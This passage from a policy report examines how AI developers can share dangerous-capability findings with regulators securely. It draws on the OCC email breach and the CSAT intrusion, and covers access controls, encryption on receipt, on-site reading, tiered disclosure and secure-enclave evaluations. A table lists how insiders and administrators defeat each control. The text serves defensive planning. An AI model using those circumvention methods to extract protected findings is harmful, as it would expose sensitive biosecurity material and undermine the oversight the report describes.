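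Some banks learned the extent of the breach from news reports in April, about eight weeks after the OCC confirmed it. A warning that late would be useless to the Friday developer, whose model is due out within a week. A developer that shares voluntarily can also stop sharing more easily than a bank, which has a legal duty to answer its supervisor. The developer and the regulator should therefore agree beforehand how quickly each will report a breach, even before it knows what the intruder read.

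### The intrusion into a chemical-security tool

A dedicated platform can also be breached. US chemical plants used the Chemical Security Assessment Tool to tell the government which dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them. CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the tool, reported in a letter to the companies that there had been an intrusion from January 23 to 26, 2024 (CISA, 2024). The intruder installed a webshell, a small program for running commands remotely, on an Ivanti network device and used it several times over two days.

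CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* lists the information the intruder may have reached, including the quantities of chemicals at each site, the location of security features, details of fences, alarms and cyber defences, and personal data on people vetted for terrorist links. CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or took any data, but it still treated the possible exposure as a major incident because of the number of people and organisations potentially affected.

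The main difference from the OCC case was where the keys were. CISA had encrypted all the information in the tool, and says the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had. At the OCC, the stolen account gave access to readable messages. CISA was assessing its own system, and intruders sometimes leave no trace of what they copy, but the design is sound. An AI regulator should likewise store the keys to its findings on a separate system from the one exposed to the internet.

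The tool held submissions dating back to June 2007, which greatly increased what a single breach could expose. CISA had not collected addresses for the people it vetted. That protected them, but it meant CISA had to ask the companies to pass on the warning.

### What can access controls stop?

Two papers recommend access controls for outside organisations that test a developer's models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) draws on practices from other industries. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports on workshops held by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The project, which Google supported, consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies. The report explicitly excludes access by government regulators, but most of its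 principles, such as need-to-know access and time limits, carry over to a regulator's staff.

Access controls on documents often rely on rights-management software. The file stays encrypted, and the reader's program checks with a server whether this person may open it. If so, the server supplies the key and a list of permitted actions, and the program disables all other actions. These controls work only while the text stays inside that program.

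| Control | What it stops or reveals | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Named readers | Stops anyone who receives a forwarded file | A reader's screenshot or exported copy, or an administrator who adds a name |
| Need-to-know group | Stops curious colleagues in other teams | A copy made by any member, or an administrator who joins the group |
| View-only display | Stops saving, printing and pasting | A photo of the screen, or an administrator who turns exporting on |
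| Expiry and recall | Stops anyone who tries to open the file too late | A screenshot or export made earlier, or an administrator who extends the deadline |
| Watermark | Reveals whose copy leaked | A cropped screenshot, a plain-text export, or an administrator with the unmarked original |
| Access log | Reveals who opened what, and when | Reading from a screenshot or exported copy, or an administrator who deletes entries |

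Lists of named readers suit small groups, such as the outside advisers whom developers must name in EU fine cases. A need-to-know group is easier to maintain, because a new member of the biology team gets access to every finding at once. But the group also grows easily, and can still include people who left the team long ago. California's need-to-know rule has this weakness unless somebody at the state's emergency office regularly checks who is in the group.

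A view-only display protects better against carelessness than against a determined insider, who can photograph 30 pages of transcripts in a few minutes. It can also cause leaks, because an official who has to quote a transcript in an assessment but cannot copy the text may photograph the page with a private phone. This workaround is similar to the fallback to plain email. A portal can avoid it by letting officials write their assessments inside the protected system, next to the transcript.

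Hurel and colleagues list "access persistence", when an outsider's access outlasts the need for it, as one of seven categories of risk. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that are disabled automatically. The EU Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations, so an evaluator's account could close soon after that. An expiry date on the document gives less protection against an intruder who is already in the system. Even if the OCC had deleted every email after 90 days, an intruder with access for 20 months could have copied each message before it was deleted.

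In the OCC case, a watermark could have misled investigators. A stolen document with an official's name on every page would have pointed to the person whose mailbox the intruder was reading. Watermarks are more useful against insiders, who know that a leaked copy will carry their name.

By April, logs had helped the OCC establish which mailboxes the intruder had entered and when, and which messages and attachments they had opened. But the first warning came from Microsoft, not the OCC's own staff. A log protects a finding only if somebody looks at it or if software raises an alarm when one account opens an unusual number of files. The portal could also send a live copy of the log to the developer, who might then spot a stranger. A dishonest administrator at the regulator could not erase both copies.

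Administrators can defeat every control in the table. Charnock and colleagues list separation of duties among the remedies, which here would mean that the person who manages the mail system cannot also grant access to findings or hold their keys. A regulator can also require two people to approve any change to the list of readers. Service accounts need the same limits as people, because an attacker will look for an account without them.

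### Encryption on receipt

An official can also encrypt a message after it arrives, even if the sender did nothing to protect it. Koh, Bellovin and Nieh, in *Why Joanie Can Encrypt*, describe a system from Columbia University called Easy Email Encryption, or E3. It works in four steps:

1. A program on the official's phone or computer downloads the new message.
2. The program encrypts it with a public key that the device created itself.
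3. It uploads the encrypted version to the mail server.
4. It deletes the readable original from the server.

The official can then read the message on that device as before, but somebody who breaks into the account finds only encrypted text. Each device has its own private key, which never leaves it. To add a laptop, the official compares a short phrase on both screens, and the program re-encrypts the old mail so that the official can read it there too. The developer does not have to exchange keys or even know that the official uses E3.

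Koh and colleagues designed E3 for a mailbox that is secure at first and is later compromised. E3 protects everything it encrypted before the break-in. They acknowledge that it cannot protect messages that arrive afterward, because these reach the server in readable form and an intruder may copy them before the official's device replaces them with encrypted copies.

E3 would have partly protected the OCC. If officials had used it before May 2023, the intruder could not have read the bodies of their older emails. For example, if a mailbox held five years of mail when the intrusion began, and new mail kept arriving at the same rate for another 20 months, E3 would have protected 60 of the 80 months' mail, or 75%. The real share could be much higher or lower, because the published reports do not break down the 150,000 emails by age.

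The remaining 25% would have included the newest and probably most valuable messages. The intruder might have missed some of those too, if they looked in only occasionally and E3 had already replaced the originals. But an intruder with administrator rights might have set the server to copy each message as it arrived. Koh and colleagues argue that new mail is a tiny part of a mailbox, which is a reasonable argument for a break-in of a few days but not for one of 20 months.

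End-to-end encryption would have protected new messages as well, as long as the keys stayed on officials' devices, which the intruder apparently never reached. But it requires the banks to encrypt, which E3 does not. Both methods leave subject lines readable and prevent the server from searching the text of messages. A regulator that has to answer records requests would need another way to search its mail, and a spare key in case an official loses a device. If it kept the spare key on the mail system, an intruder like the OCC's could find it.

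For the Friday developer, E3 at the regulator would be a useful second layer. It would protect last year's elicitation methods, which may still work on current models. It should not be the only protection for a finding about a model that comes out next week.

### Reading without receiving a copy

The developer can also let the regulator read a finding on site instead of sending a copy. Charnock and colleagues list on-site review rooms, escorts and checks on visitors among the safeguards that other industries use. An official would visit the developer's office, hand over any phone, and read the transcripts on a computer with no network connection. An intruder in the regulator's mailbox would find no transcripts, and the official could not forward them by mistake.

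The OCC case is evidence that this can work at scale, since examiners inside the banks could keep working while electronic sharing was suspended. But bank examiners visit the same institutions for years. An AI regulator in Brussels may have only one official who understands a biology transcript, and the developer may be in California. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), routine outside scrutiny needs scalable technical infrastructure and simpler procedures.

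Reading at the developer's office also weakens the regulator's position. The developer can see which pages the official studies most closely, and the regulator has no copy to prove what it saw if a dispute arises later. The official can reduce the second problem by keeping a record of the file's hash, or fingerprint, which will not match any altered version the developer produces.

The first problem would be avoided if the official read the document at the regulator's office, on an encrypted laptop that the developer brought and took back afterwards. In either place the official will make notes, and notes that describe an elicitation method are a dangerous-capability finding, so the regulator has to store them as carefully as it would have stored the transcript.

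A remote session is the closest substitute for a visit. The document stays on the developer's server, and the official sees only an image of each page through a temporary account. As with other view-only displays, the official could still photograph the screen, but access could be ready within an hour if the official had enrolled beforehand.

### A short notice and a restricted annex

Most people who handle a finding do not need all of it. The developer can send a notice of one or two pages through the ordinary secure channel and keep the tasks, transcripts and method in an annex with stricter rules. The notice can include the annex's fingerprint, so that the regulator can later check that the annex is the same one the developer had when it sent the notice.

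Charnock and colleagues offer a ready-made way to divide the material. They sort what a developer might tell an outside evaluator about its internal tests into three tiers:

- Minimal: bare assertions about the tests, for instance a yes or no on whether any results conflict.
- Substantial: a description of the method, the sample size and the range of uncertainty around each score.
- Comprehensive: full reports, including transcripts from red-teaming and an analysis of how well the safeguards worked.

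METR has already received first-tier information from OpenAI, which attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. METR did not have to store any transcripts to learn this, but it had to take OpenAI's word for it.

These tiers belong to a broader scale of three access levels, AL1 to AL3. At AL1, an evaluator can only question the model and gets minimal information. At AL2, the evaluator also gets partial access to the model's internals, along with substantial information. At AL3, the evaluator can examine and alter the internals and gets comprehensive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models whose capabilities have increased sharply. They admit that a comprehensive disclosure could reveal details about specific pathogens. They recommend redacting whatever the results do not depend on and restricting the riskiest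 reports to evaluators with strong security.

A regulator could adopt the same principle and ask for the annex only when the notice gives it a reason to. The notice might be enough for a routine update. The Friday model has crossed a biology threshold, so somebody has to read the transcripts, but it could be two named specialists instead of a whole department. Keeping the annex separate doesn't work if people copy it into their replies, so follow-up questions should cite page numbers instead of quoting the text.

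### Hardware that releases only the result

If the regulator mainly wants to check a score, it may not need the test material. A computer can run the test in a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor. The enclave's memory stays encrypted with keys that the computer's operator does not have. The developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and neither sees the other's input.

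The regulator can use remote attestation to check what ran inside the enclave. The processor signs a report containing a fingerprint of the software that started there. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, whoever relies on the report checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches software they trust, and that the report is fresh and not a copy of an old one.

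Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a complete procedure on this basis. On starting up, the enclave creates a new key pair and attests that the public key is its own. The developer uses that key to send in the encrypted model, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The enclave runs the test in an isolated compartment and releases one overall result. It then signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model, program and questions to that result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

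#### What does it cost?

Schnabl and colleagues tested the procedure on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using ordinary processors rented from Amazon. They report that it cost 2.2 times as much as using the same processors without an enclave, and 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. But their price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) for the enclave and $0.12 for the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the cost of the ordinary processors without the enclave relative to the GPU.

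Speed is a bigger obstacle than price. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the GPU. Running a test with 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each in the enclave would cost only $58 at these rates but take more than six days. The GPU would finish in under an hour and a half.

Newer hardware removes most of this penalty, because some GPUs now have protected modes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1–3% on a newer chip with good settings and 30–40% with poor ones. They work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure how long attestation and start-up take. But the comparisons within each test are careful, and both studies found that the slowdown can be small.

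The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' test had another drawback. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. Their procedure can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that it is equally capable. A compressed model might score below a biology threshold that the original crosses.

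#### The first trials

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot in which the non-profit and staff from the UK institute and Anthropic ran a biology dataset against an open model that stood in for Anthropic's own. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports that the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on an H100 in Google's cloud. One test used private questions from MLCommons, a benchmarking organisation, and another used private prompts on harmful content from Singapore's AI safety institute.

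These trials show that the method works outside a laboratory, but one used an open model, which has no secrets to protect, and the other used Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. Nobody has yet reported a trial of the hardest case, a double-blind test of a large unreleased model on dangerous biology questions, where both sides would have much more to lose.

The choice of Google's cloud also matters because Google has physical access to the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that enclaves are not designed to be secure against someone with such access. Schnabl and colleagues are more confident because an enclave encrypts its memory. If the survey is right, questions that must stay secret from Google would be safer outside its data centres, for example in a neutral one with guards whom both sides trust.

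Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so a regulator can choose which signature to trust. But this would put the model and the questions in several places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

#### What a signed result can replace

A signed result proves that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the questions were good or that the testers tried hard enough to draw the capability out. For the Friday finding, it could replace the pages of scores and sample tasks, as long as the regulator had approved the test beforehand. Only the score from those pages would then have to leave the enclave.

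The transcripts are harder to replace. If the score is alarming, the regulator will want to know whether the model produced a working protocol or a plausible mistake, and a specialist has to read the answers to find out. The enclave could encrypt a few transcripts to that specialist's key. The specialist also needs the method, and a supervised reading may still be the safest way to share both.
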